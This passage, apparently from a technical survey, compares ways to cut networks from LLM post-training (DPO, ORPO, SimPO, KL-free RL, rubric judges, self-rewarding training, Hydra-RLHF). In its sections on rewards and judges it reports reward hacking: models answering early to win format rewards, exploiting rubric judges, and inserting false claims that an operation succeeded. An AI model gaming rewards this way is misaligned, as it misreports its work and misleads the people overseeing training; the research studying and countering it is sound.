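DPO drops the reward model and the critic but still compares the policy with a reference model. GRPO and RLOO, in their usual forms, also make this comparison. The reference model never trains, so it takes up only a tenth of DPO's memory. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, removing it saves 70 to 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter policy, which is the size of one copy at 1 or 2 bytes per parameter.

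In reinforcement learning, the reference model limits how far the policy drifts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual setup, in which the reward model scores the response once, at the end, while the KL penalty is spread over the tokens. The penalty for each token is β times the difference between its log-probability under the policy and under the reference model.

In DPO, the reference model defines the implicit reward, and deleting it from the loss would make the loss depend on response length from the start. Suppose the preferred response has 60 tokens, the rejected one has 40, and before DPO training, the policy gives both an average log-probability of −1 per token, for totals of −60 and −40. With a reference model, both log-ratios start at 0, so the responses are tied and the loss is 0.69. Without one, the preferred response starts 20 behind only because it is longer. At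 a β of 0.1, the loss is then 2.13, and much of the training would go into making long text more probable.

### Storing the log-probabilities

DPO trains on a fixed dataset with a fixed reference model, so the reference log-probabilities never change. A team can load the reference model once, save its log-probability for each response, and unload it before training starts. DPO needs only one number per response, so 100,000 preference pairs require 200,000 numbers, or 0.8 MB at 4 bytes each.

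Storing the reference model's log-probabilities for each response gives the same loss as keeping the model in memory. It saves no computation in a single pass through the data, because the reference model still has to process every response once. Over three passes through the data, it cuts the total computation per pair from the equivalent of 24 forward passes to 20.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduces a method with no reference model. With an 8-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, the method used about 10% less memory and 20% less run time than ordinary DPO. The memory figure agrees with the byte count. The paper notes that DPO could use as little memory if it ran the reference passes separately, though this was not standard practice. A team could therefore get the same memory saving without changing the loss.

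Stored values don't work for freshly sampled responses, because nobody can score a response before the policy has written it. Iterative DPO falls in between: the responses are fixed within a round, so the reference model can score them at the start of the round and then leave the GPUs. Online DPO would have to bring it back at every update. (A policy that trains only LoRA adapters can avoid the second copy by switching them off.)

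### ORPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, removed both the reference model and the separate supervised fine-tuning stage. They had noticed that fine-tuning a small model on preferred responses alone also made the rejected responses more probable, since the two are often similar in style. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) therefore adds a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

$$L = -\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{1 - p(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{1 - p(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

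Here $p$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities rather than the probability of the whole response, so length matters less. The fractions are odds, so a $p$ of 0.6 gives odds of 1.5.

If $p$ is 0.6 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the fine-tuning term is 0.51 and the odds-ratio term is 0.37. With λ at 0.1, which Hong and colleagues used for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the total is 0.55. Most of the loss comes from the fine-tuning term, which anchors the policy to the preferred responses in the dataset instead of to an earlier version of itself. Under DPO, the preferred response can lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more, but ORPO's fine-tuning term penalizes this.

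Hong and colleagues point out that ORPO needs two forward passes per pair, half as many as DPO. Total computation falls by only about a quarter, because most of it goes into training the policy.

In the original tests with 1.3-billion-parameter models, a reward model scored ORPO's responses higher than DPO's in 70.9% of comparisons on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and 57.8% on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged responses. With 125-million-parameter models, DPO's responses scored higher more often on both datasets. Hong and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B with DPO but couldn't evaluate the text it produced, so their DPO baseline may have been weak.

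In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues separated the effects of ORPO's two changes. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length. The original single-stage ORPO scored 14.8%, and DPO after supervised fine-tuning scored 23.4%. When they fine-tuned the model first and then trained it with only the odds-ratio term, ORPO scored 24.1%. Keeping the fine-tuning term in that second stage reduced the score to 13.4%.

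In this test, merging the stages hurt performance, but leaving out the reference model did not. The best version had no explicit loss term to keep the model from drifting too far during training, but it stayed useful because it started from a fine-tuned model and trained for one pass at a low learning rate.

### SimPO

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) uses the policy's average log-probability per token as the reward and asks for a minimum gap, γ, between the two responses:

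$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log \pi(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

$|y|$ is the number of tokens. In the example with 60 and 40 tokens, both averages are −1, so dividing by length restores the tie that the reference model provided. But this division corrects only for length. A response full of rare names has a low average log-probability however good it is, and a reference model would correct for that too.

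Suppose training moves the averages to −0.8 and −1.1, with β at 2 and γ at 1. The scaled gap is 0.6, which falls 0.4 short of the margin, and the loss is 0.91. Without the margin, the loss would be 0.44. The margin therefore makes training push harder to widen the gap on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's margin and length averaging both matter. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, SimPO scored 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.8% without the margin and 11.9% without length averaging. Removing length averaging also led to long, repetitive responses.

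SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists the target margin as SimPO's form of regularization, but the margin pushes the scores of the two responses apart and doesn't limit how far the policy moves. Meng and colleagues found that larger margins lowered the probability of the preferred responses and eventually made the model worse. They attribute SimPO's small measured drift to a low learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of language models. They also concede that the policy could in principle reach a low loss while its responses degenerate.

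*Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) reports a mild version of this problem. SimPO alone sometimes made the model stray from its instructions, so the researchers added an ordinary fine-tuning term, much as ORPO does.

Meng and colleagues' own comparison favoured SimPO clearly. These are their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Starting model | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
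|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on open data | 15.1 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on open data | 18.2 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 28.5 | 44.7 |

The gap narrowed when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned every method, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. On Arena-Hard, their 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 21.5% with SimPO, 20.9% with two-stage ORPO and 19.0% with DPO, each with an uncertainty of about two points. On summarization, all three won between 90% and 92% of comparisons. The reference model did seem to help when the starting model had seen little supervised data. With 1% to 5% of the usual fine-tuning set, DPO and IPO did better than the methods without a reference.

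Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, reports much more erratic results on grade-school math. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, SimPO scored 38.7% and DPO scored 49.1%. With 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored higher, at 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%.

These results are hard to use because Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5. To meet Li's margin, the preferred response's average log-probability has to exceed the rejected response's by 5, which makes its typical token about 150 times as probable. Under the recommended settings, a factor of about 1.2 to 2.1 is enough. The poor result at 1.5 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence against SimPO, and even weaker evidence that a preference loss needs a reference model. In the same study, ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO at that size, though the difference wasn't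 significant after correction for the number of methods tested.

### Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, setting β to zero removes the need for a reference model. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 2025 open recipe for training reasoning models, both do this. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also sets β to zero when training Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on math. It keeps the clipping, which doesn't use the reference model. In this GRPO setup, if a program checks the answers, the policy is the only network left.

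Practice is divided, however. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) still describes the penalty as a common addition to training with checkable answers.

Dropping the penalty saves little memory or time, so the effect on learning is a stronger reason to do it.

The penalty for drifting from the reference model adds up across tokens, so on long responses it can outweigh the reward. Suppose training makes each token of a 4,000-token solution 5% more probable than it was under the reference model. The log-ratio is about 0.05 per token, or 200 for the whole solution. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty is 4, while a correct answer earns a reward of 1. An unchanged policy that got the problem wrong would score higher. A much smaller β avoids this but leaves the penalty with little influence. A model that is learning to reason at length has to write text that its starting version would rarely have written,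 so much of the drift is desirable.

The need for a frozen reference copy also depends on the type of reward. A reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy drifts, but a program that compares a final answer with the known one works equally well on any text. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes such exact rewards as reliable and says the policy cannot directly manipulate them.

That is true of the comparison itself but not always of the whole reward. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes models that earned the reward for a correct answer in the right format by giving the answer early, without detailed reasoning, or by putting the reasoning outside its assigned place. The paper penalizes these behaviours in the reward. A KL penalty would discourage them only if the reference model rarely behaved that way, and it would also discourage useful changes.

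Some teams keep the penalty even when answers can be checked. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses it to limit drift and stabilize training when there are few problems to train on. Its reference can be a moving average of the policy's weights instead of a fixed copy. A moving reference lets the policy change gradually over a long run, but it still takes the memory of a second network.

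### Do other abilities suffer?

Li measured how training without a KL penalty affected a model's other abilities. A token-level version of GRPO without this penalty raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school math from 31.2% to 58.0%. Its average on three general benchmarks of reasoning and common sense barely changed, from 59.30% to 59.48%. That average was 59.24% after DPO, which used a reference model, and 59.01% after SimPO, which did not.

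These runs were short, and multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's writing or its safety training. Li also set the penalty to zero in every reinforcement learning run, so the study can't show whether a small penalty would have done better or worse. One variant, CISPO, collapsed to 5.2% on the math problems. The successful version also had no penalty, so the missing penalty can't fully explain the collapse.

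A reference model doesn't guarantee that the trained model keeps its other abilities. InstructGPT got worse on some benchmarks despite its KL penalty, and Lanchantin and colleagues' chat-only DPO run got worse at math. In both cases, a broader mix of training data preserved abilities that the reference model had not.

The case for the penalty is stronger when the rewards come from a learned model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* warns that without it, a policy can start producing gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward. The penalty only reduces this risk, as Santacroce and colleagues' StackExchange runs showed. Still, successful runs with exact math rewards don't show that the penalty is safe to remove when a network does the scoring, and the small memory saving doesn't justify losing its protection.

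## Can programmatic checks or the policy's own judgements replace the reward model?

Even without a critic or a reference model, training needs something to score the policy's responses. For some tasks, a short program can do this. For others, the policy can judge its own responses, which removes the need for a separate reward model but makes the reward depend on the weights that training is changing.

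### Answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward, which is usually 1 or 0. For a math problem with a known answer, the program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the correct one. For code, it runs the response against a test suite. The program runs on CPUs, so it takes no GPU memory. It also needs no preference pairs, and training can't make it more lenient.

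These programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested an open-source checker called Math-Verify on 549 correct and 549 incorrect responses. The checker accepted only 15 of the incorrect responses, but only 345 of the correct ones, often because it couldn't parse an answer in an unusual format. A language model with 4 billion parameters accepted 543 correct responses and 58 incorrect ones.

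Programmatic checks tend to err by withholding deserved rewards, which may be less harmful than giving undeserved ones. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) describes arithmetic runs in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up better with the first kind of error than with the same total amount of the second.

Programs can also check whether a response follows some types of instruction, such as length limits and required keywords. The IFEval benchmark covers 25 such types in 541 prompts. In *Soft-SVeRL*, training with a rule-based checker for the same types raised the IFEval score of Cohere's Command R7B model from 73.9% to 88.9%.

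Most questions about human values can't be checked by a program. Suppose someone asks for help declining a friend's wedding invitation. A program can confirm that the message is under 150 words, but not that it is honest and kind. There is no single correct message to compare it with, and two good ones may share hardly any phrases. A program can also block a list of slurs, but it can't reliably tell abuse from a history lesson that quotes those slurs.

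### Rubrics need a judge

A rubric breaks a good response down into written criteria, each with a weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The wedding message might have to decline clearly (weight 1.0), avoid a made-up excuse (0.9) and suggest celebrating another time (0.3). A message that makes up an excuse but meets the other two criteria gets 1.3/2.2, or 0.59. With a single criterion that a program can check, the formula reduces to an ordinary verifiable reward.

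Checking a criterion such as whether an excuse is made up usually takes a language model, called a judge. A rubric therefore replaces the trained reward model with another network. If the judge checks each criterion separately, it makes 160 judgements per prompt for 16 responses and ten criteria. It can instead read the whole rubric and give each response one overall score, which worked best for Gunjal and colleagues.

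The judge doesn't have to be large or expensive. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that judging cost about $12 in total for 50 training steps on roughly 320 prompts. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter policy with a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose weights take about 3.4 GB in half precision.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that physicians wrote rubrics for. When the training reward came from a judge that rated responses from 1 to 10, the model scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and giving it a generated rubric instead raised it to 32.0%. Rubrics generated from reference answers did best, at 35.9%, slightly ahead of the physicians' rubrics at 34.8%. HealthBench also grades responses with rubrics,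 so it may favour models trained on them.

*Soft-SVeRL* separates the effect of the judge from that of the rubric by training Command R7B with two judges and three sources of criteria, which it calls checklists. These are the IFEval scores after 200 steps, in percent.

| Judge | Checklist by the starting policy | Checklist by DeepSeek-R1 | True constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.1 | 82.4 | 85.9 |
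| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.0 | 84.0 | 86.6 |

The rule-based checker reached 87.2% in the same number of steps. When the judges were given the true constraints, their errors lowered the score by at most 1.3 points. DeepSeek-R1's imperfect checklists lowered it by another 2.6 to 3.5 points. Judging kindness is harder than judging length, so the judge would probably matter more for questions of value.

The policy can also exploit the judge and the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked each criterion that the training judge had newly marked as met. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge on medical questions, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these decisions early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge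 in their training runs, so some of their gains may come from its mistakes.

A stronger judge doesn't help when the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three strong judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Omissions are a particular problem in rubrics for human values, because nobody can list every way a response might be manipulative or disrespectful.

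One response is to keep rewriting the rubrics during training. In *EvoLM* (2026), a rubric generator trains alongside the policy and is rewarded when its criteria help a fixed judge rank pairs of the policy's responses correctly. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* uses a single network as both policy and rubric generator. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) does the same for criteria about reasoning. In the first two designs, a frozen network still decides whether a response meets the criteria.

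### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the policy to judge its own responses in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging responses. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each one out of 5 three times, and the three scores were averaged. The responses with the highest and lowest averages formed a preference pair for iterative DPO, and the updated model wrote and scored the responses in the next round.

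The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% after the initial fine-tuning to 15.4% after one round of DPO and 20.4% after two. Its judgements also agreed more closely with human rankings. But the model didn't improve at math or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

In later experiments, the gains soon ran out. When *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-corrected win rate rose from 26.9% to 34.9% over the first three rounds but only to 35.5% in the fourth. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the win rate of a similar model that judged itself fell from 21.8% to 16.9% in the third round. That experiment reused the same prompts in every round, which may have made the drop worse.

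### URPO: writing and judging in one training loop

After the initial fine-tuning, Yuan and colleagues' model had no outside check on its judgements. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Unified Reward & Policy Optimization, which keeps training the policy to judge while it learns to write. The method mixes three kinds of data in each batch and turns them all into prompts that the policy answers in text, so a single GRPO loop can train on everything.

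**Checkable problems** work as usual. The policy writes eight solutions to a math or coding problem, and a program gives each one a reward.

**Preference data** becomes a judging task. The prompt contains a question and two or more responses that people or an AI have already ranked, and the policy writes a score for each response. Its reward is Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree:

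$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If the correct order is A, B, C and the policy scores them 8, 5 and 6, two of the three pairs are in the right order and the reward is 1/3. The policy writes eight such judgements for each prompt, and GRPO reinforces those that best match the correct order.

Open instructions have no answer to check, so the policy scores its own responses. It writes eight, reads them all in one prompt, and gives each a score that serves as its reward. For example, with only four responses scored 7, 5, 8 and 4, the average would be 6, and the advantages before division by the standard deviation would be +1, −1, +2 and −2. Adding a point to every score would leave the advantages unchanged, so the policy can't gain by being more generous to every response. But if it ranks a worse response above a better one,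 training will still favor the worse one.

Lu and colleagues leave out the open instructions for the first 100 steps so that the policy learns to judge before it depends on its own scores. They also set the KL penalty to zero, so the policy is the only network in the loop. Leaving out a full-size reward model saves only 10% of the memory by the byte count, but it also removes the need to train one. Judging adds some computation, since a prompt containing eight responses of up to 4,096 tokens each can reach about 33,000 tokens.

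The comparison runs used GRPO with a separate reward model, either one that outputs a number or a generative one that writes scores as URPO does. All runs started from Qwen2.5-7B. RewardBench measures how often a judge picks the better response, and the two GRPO rows show the separate reward model's score.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Math average | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.61 | 24.73 | 57.22 |
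| GRPO, numerical reward model | 36.40 | 32.08 | 79.68 |
| GRPO, generative reward model | 42.24 | 32.66 | 83.55 |
| URPO, all three kinds of data | 44.84 | 35.66 | – |
| URPO without open instructions | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| URPO without checkable problems | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| URPO without preference data | – | – | 62.39 |

In Lu and colleagues' main results, URPO beat the generative reward model by 44.84 to 42.24 on AlpacaEval, 35.66 to 32.66 on math and 85.15 to 83.55 on RewardBench. URPO's scores come from two different models. The one that scored 85.15 trained without open instructions, so it never used its own scores as rewards. Its result shows that math practice and judging practice can be combined well in training, but it is not evidence that a policy becomes a better judge by judging itself.

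The math gain has a similar problem, because a program supplied the math rewards in every run. URPO's policy also trained on preference data, which the GRPO policies saw only through their reward models, and this may have helped. The gain is also less consistent than the one on AlpacaEval. On Qwen3-8B, URPO averaged 39.57 on math and the generative reward model 39.75, while URPO led on AlpacaEval by 39.25 to 36.77. On a Llama 3.1 model that others had already trained further on reasoning, URPO led on both. (Reinforcement learning on the ordinary Llama 3.1 model had collapsed.)

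When trained without preference data, URPO's policy scored only 62.39 on RewardBench, a little above the untrained model. URPO removes the reward model but still needs the preference labels that would have trained it.

### When the judge shares the policy's mistakes

If a policy has wrongly learned that antibiotics cure colds, it may recommend them to a patient, and it will probably score that response highly. Training then makes the policy more likely to give the same advice. A separate judge can also be wrong, but it is less likely to make the same mistakes.

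This is different from a model's general preference for its own writing. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured that preference in 20 models and found eight favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models', and three were close to neutral. In URPO, the same policy writes every response to an open instruction, so a general preference would raise or lower all the scores together, and the harm comes instead from misjudging which response is better.

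In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the shared weights add to the harm. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on safety questions, with GPT-5 as an outside check. The model's judgements initially agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and three rounds of self-rewarding training raised its answer quality from 89.9% to 92.2%. They then flipped some of the correct judgements, which cut the initial agreement to 72.1%.

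Two runs shared the same first update. In one, the updated model kept judging its own answers, and their quality fell by a further 12.8 points by the third round. In the other, a frozen copy did the judging, and quality fell by only a further 0.1 points. When initial agreement was 17.0%, the further falls were 48.8 points with self-judging and 6.0 with the frozen judge. This is strong evidence that the feedback between writing and judging can turn moderate errors into a collapse, at least for this model and task.

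*Soft-SVeRL* found that training could collapse without any added errors when one network wrote the responses, judged them with yes or no, and trained in both roles on its own verdicts. The network's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. In such a setup, the reward can rise because the responses improve or because yes verdicts become more frequent. Once nearly every verdict is yes, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

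Several changes together prevented this. The network also trained on judging examples with known labels and on confident judgements of its own recent responses. It judged each item eight times, and a penalty discouraged it from approving responses that had failed. With these changes, it reached 77.0% after 100 steps. With the external judges, it reached 84.2% and 85.0%, but after 500 steps, so the gap isn't a fair measure of how much worse self-judging is.

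Freezing the judge prevents the feedback but doesn't make the judge better. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting policy as its judge, which takes as much memory as a reward model of the same size. When *Soft-SVeRL* used the starting policy as a fixed judge, the IFEval score after 200 steps was 73.8%, no better than before training.

Gains from self-judging may also fail to carry over to new problems. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) trained one LoRA adapter both to write code and to evaluate it, using results from running the programs as extra supervision. Performance improved on the training problems but not on unseen ones.

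### Cooper: a separate reward model that keeps learning

The policy can learn to exploit a separate judge. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to simulate the environments agents work in, the policy raised its scores by inserting statements that an operation had succeeded. The project addressed this partly by having a rule-based check supply some of the reward.

Cooper, which Hong, Yan and colleagues introduced, instead updates the reward model throughout training. The reward model scores each response using the question and a reference answer, and GRPO trains the policy on those scores. Cooper then trains the reward model to score a correct response above an incorrect one, with the same pairwise loss as an ordinary reward model. Math-Verify picks the correct response from the policy's latest attempts, since the answers it accepts are usually right. An assistant language model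 rewrites that response to end in a wrong answer, and Math-Verify checks that the new answer is wrong.

The table gives average accuracy on five math benchmarks, in percent.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 57.48 | 42.19 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.80 |
| Cooper | 58.02 | 42.69 |

Both models did far worse after reinforcement learning with the frozen reward model than they did before it. (The paper prints 38.91 for Qwen with the frozen reward model, but the five scores beside it average 29.2.) Qwen's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark began to collapse around step 120, while the rewards climbed to nearly 1. With Cooper, rewards stayed around 0.5, and the reward model's accuracy on a separate test held steady at about 89.7%.

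These results are good evidence for updating the reward model instead of freezing it. They are weaker evidence for using a reward model at all, because Cooper beat the programmatic check by only about half a point. By the byte count, training a policy and a reward model of 1.5 billion parameters each, with a frozen reference copy, takes 57 GB, excluding the assistant model. Without the reward model, it takes 30 GB.

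Cooper also depends on a program that can recognize correct answers, so it can't be used as it stands for most questions of human values. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) applies a similar idea to open-ended questions, using ranked responses as the outside check. Its policy and rubric generator start as separate copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, and training both takes 288 GB by the same count.

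## Can one network play several roles?

In URPO, one network both generates responses and judges them. PPO's roles can share networks too. The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference model and the critic as a copy of the reward model, and PPO changes only the copies. A system that stores those changes separately from the original weights can fill all four roles without four full networks.

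### Switching adapters on and off

A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$. For an input $x$, the layer computes

$$Wx + BAx$$

At a width of 4,096, a square weight matrix has 16.8 million entries. If the adapter's rank (its inner width) is 128, $A$ and $B$ together have about 1.05 million entries, or 6% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted network initially behaves exactly like the base network.

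Training never changes $W$, so skipping $BAx$ gives back the original network. Santacroce and colleagues switch off the policy's adapter to recover the reference model, and the critic's adapter to recover the reward model. This requires two full networks instead of four and saves about 20% of the memory. They report no loss in performance.

The full design, Hydra-RLHF (2023), merges the remaining two networks. It first trains one network with two output layers, called heads. One head predicts the next token and learns to reproduce the preferred response in each preference pair. The other predicts the reward score and learns from the usual pairwise loss, weighted by 0.1. PPO then uses this network as its frozen base.

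During PPO, the base model generates a response with the policy's adapter on, then predicts the reward with the critic's adapter on. With both adapters off, a single pass gives the reward score from one head and the reference log-probabilities from the other. The update changes only the two adapters.

The joint training stage needs preference pairs, so an ordinary set of demonstrations isn't enough. If the labelers ranked several responses, the stage should use only the pairs that include the best one, or the network would learn to write second-best answers.

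Adapter switching saves more memory than computation. An adapter changes the hidden states (the network's internal results) throughout the network, so the policy and the critic still need separate passes. Only the reward and reference models share a pass, which reduces the ten forward passes per response counted earlier to nine.

### Hydra-RLHF's results

Santacroce and colleagues compared Hydra-PPO with LoRA-PPO, which also trains adapters but keeps four full networks. With Llama 7B, the models took up 15.9 GB per GPU in Hydra-PPO and 53.2 GB in LoRA-PPO. The researchers used the freed memory to process four responses at a time on each GPU instead of one. Total memory was then similar, at 71.1 GB for Hydra-PPO and 68.0 GB for LoRA-PPO, but Hydra-PPO took 6.47 seconds per response, compared with 18.75 for LoRA-PPO.

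All of that gain came from generation and scoring, which took 4.88 seconds instead of 17.23, while the update took slightly longer. A system that moves idle models to main memory already has room for larger batches, so it would probably gain less.

GPT-4 then compared each method's responses with those of every other method. The table gives average win rates in percent, over four datasets for Llama and two for OPT, an older family of models.

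| Training | Full networks in PPO | Adapters | Llama 7B | OPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | – | 48.6 | 49.1 |
| LoRA-PPO | 4 | 2 | 50.7 | 56.6 |
| Joint supervised and reward training only | – | – | 48.5 | 43.5 |
| Hydra-PPO | 1 | 2 | 55.5 | 52.3 |
| Hydra-PPO with one joint adapter | 1 | 1 | 46.5 | 47.5 |

On Llama 7B, Hydra-PPO had a higher win rate than LoRA-PPO on all four datasets. Santacroce and colleagues suggest that joint training produced a better reward model. If so, the gain came from the stage before PPO rather than from sharing a network during PPO.

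The smaller model, OPT 1.3B, was also behind before PPO began, scoring 5.6 points lower after joint training than after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. PPO then added 8.8 points to the Hydra model and 7.5 to the ordinarily fine-tuned one, so switching adapters did no visible harm. The authors suspect that a model this small lacks the capacity to learn both tasks at once.

Using one adapter for both the policy and the critic saved only another 1.6 GB of model memory. On Llama 7B, it scored 9 points lower than using two adapters, and lower than the models trained without PPO. It was also highly unstable, and finding workable settings took several attempts. Both versions used the same frozen base, so this is fairly good evidence that the policy and the critic interfere with each other when they train the same weights.

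### What adapter training gives up

Switching adapters off recovers the reference model only if the policy trains through an adapter, because full training overwrites the original weights. Sharing a base therefore gives up whatever quality adapters lose compared with full training. Santacroce and colleagues couldn't measure that loss because they estimated that full PPO would need 220 GB per GPU.

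Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google compared adapters with full training in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using a REINFORCE-based method with a critic. With adapters of rank 16, the PaLM 2 S model scored within 2 points of full training on harmlessness, helpfulness and summaries of Reddit posts. It scored 2.3 points higher than full training on summaries of chat messages and 4.8 points higher on operating a phone's interface. Adapters cut peak memory in the reinforcement learning stage by 20% to 26% and made that stage 1.05 to 1.3 times as fast.

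The results were worse for the smallest PaLM 2 model. Its Reddit summaries won 48.4% of comparisons after full training but only 31.7% with adapters. Sidahmed and colleagues call the shortfall at this size marginal, which is true of most tasks but not of Reddit summarization. Sharing is also least necessary for a small model, because its four networks take less memory.

In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) used a shared base so that PPO for models of 7 and 29 billion parameters would fit on a cluster of A100s. The policy, critic and reward model each had their own adapter and head, and the base alone served as the reference model. This design uses three adapters instead of Hydra's two, but it avoids the joint training stage that hurt OPT 1.3B. They found no significant difference in quality between a reward model trained through an adapter and one trained in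 full.

A shared base also requires every role to use a model of the same size. Kutalev and Markoff themselves argue that a reward model should be larger than the policy it scores, which a shared base rules out. Santacroce and colleagues concede that sharing saves less memory when the separate critic and reward model it replaces are small.

### A critic head on the policy

A critic can also share the policy's computation, as an extra head on the policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the usual formula:

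$$V(s_t) = w^\top h_t + b$$

Here $h_t$ is the policy's last hidden state at token $t$. At a width of 4,096, the head has 4,097 parameters. The pass that gives the next-token probabilities also gives the predicted reward, so the critic needs no separate passes. By the earlier counts, computation falls from ten forward passes per response to about six, and memory with 7-billion-parameter networks falls from 280 GB to about 154 GB. GRPO with a reward model needs the same, but this design keeps a prediction for every token. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) uses the same arrangement but predicts at the end of each reasoning step.

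When the critic and policy share weights, the critic's loss can change the policy, because its gradient flows back from the critic's head into the weights that generate the responses. A new head's errors can be very large. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) logged the training of a separate critic for math problems with rewards of 0 or 1. At the start, its average prediction was about −5.5 and its loss was 19; by the end, the loss had fallen to about 0.05. These errors did not harm the policy because the critic had its own network. With shared weights, they could disrupt a policy that already works well.

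A common solution is to block the critic's gradient at the hidden state. The critic's loss then trains only the critic's head, and the policy's loss trains the rest of the network. *ADAPT* (2026), a navigation system built on a multimodal model, does this to avoid interference, particularly while the critic is still adjusting to the scale of the rewards.

The experimental support for blocking comes from research outside language models. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) found that separate networks trained stably, while a shared one did worse unless it was frozen during the critic's updates. (The paper's list of designs seems to swap the descriptions of the two shared versions, but its conclusion is clear.) The policy in these control tasks learned from both old and new data, so the result may not fully carry over to PPO with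 a pretrained language model.

Blocking also has a drawback, because the head can then use only the information already in the policy's hidden states, and a linear head can use only what a weighted sum can extract from them.

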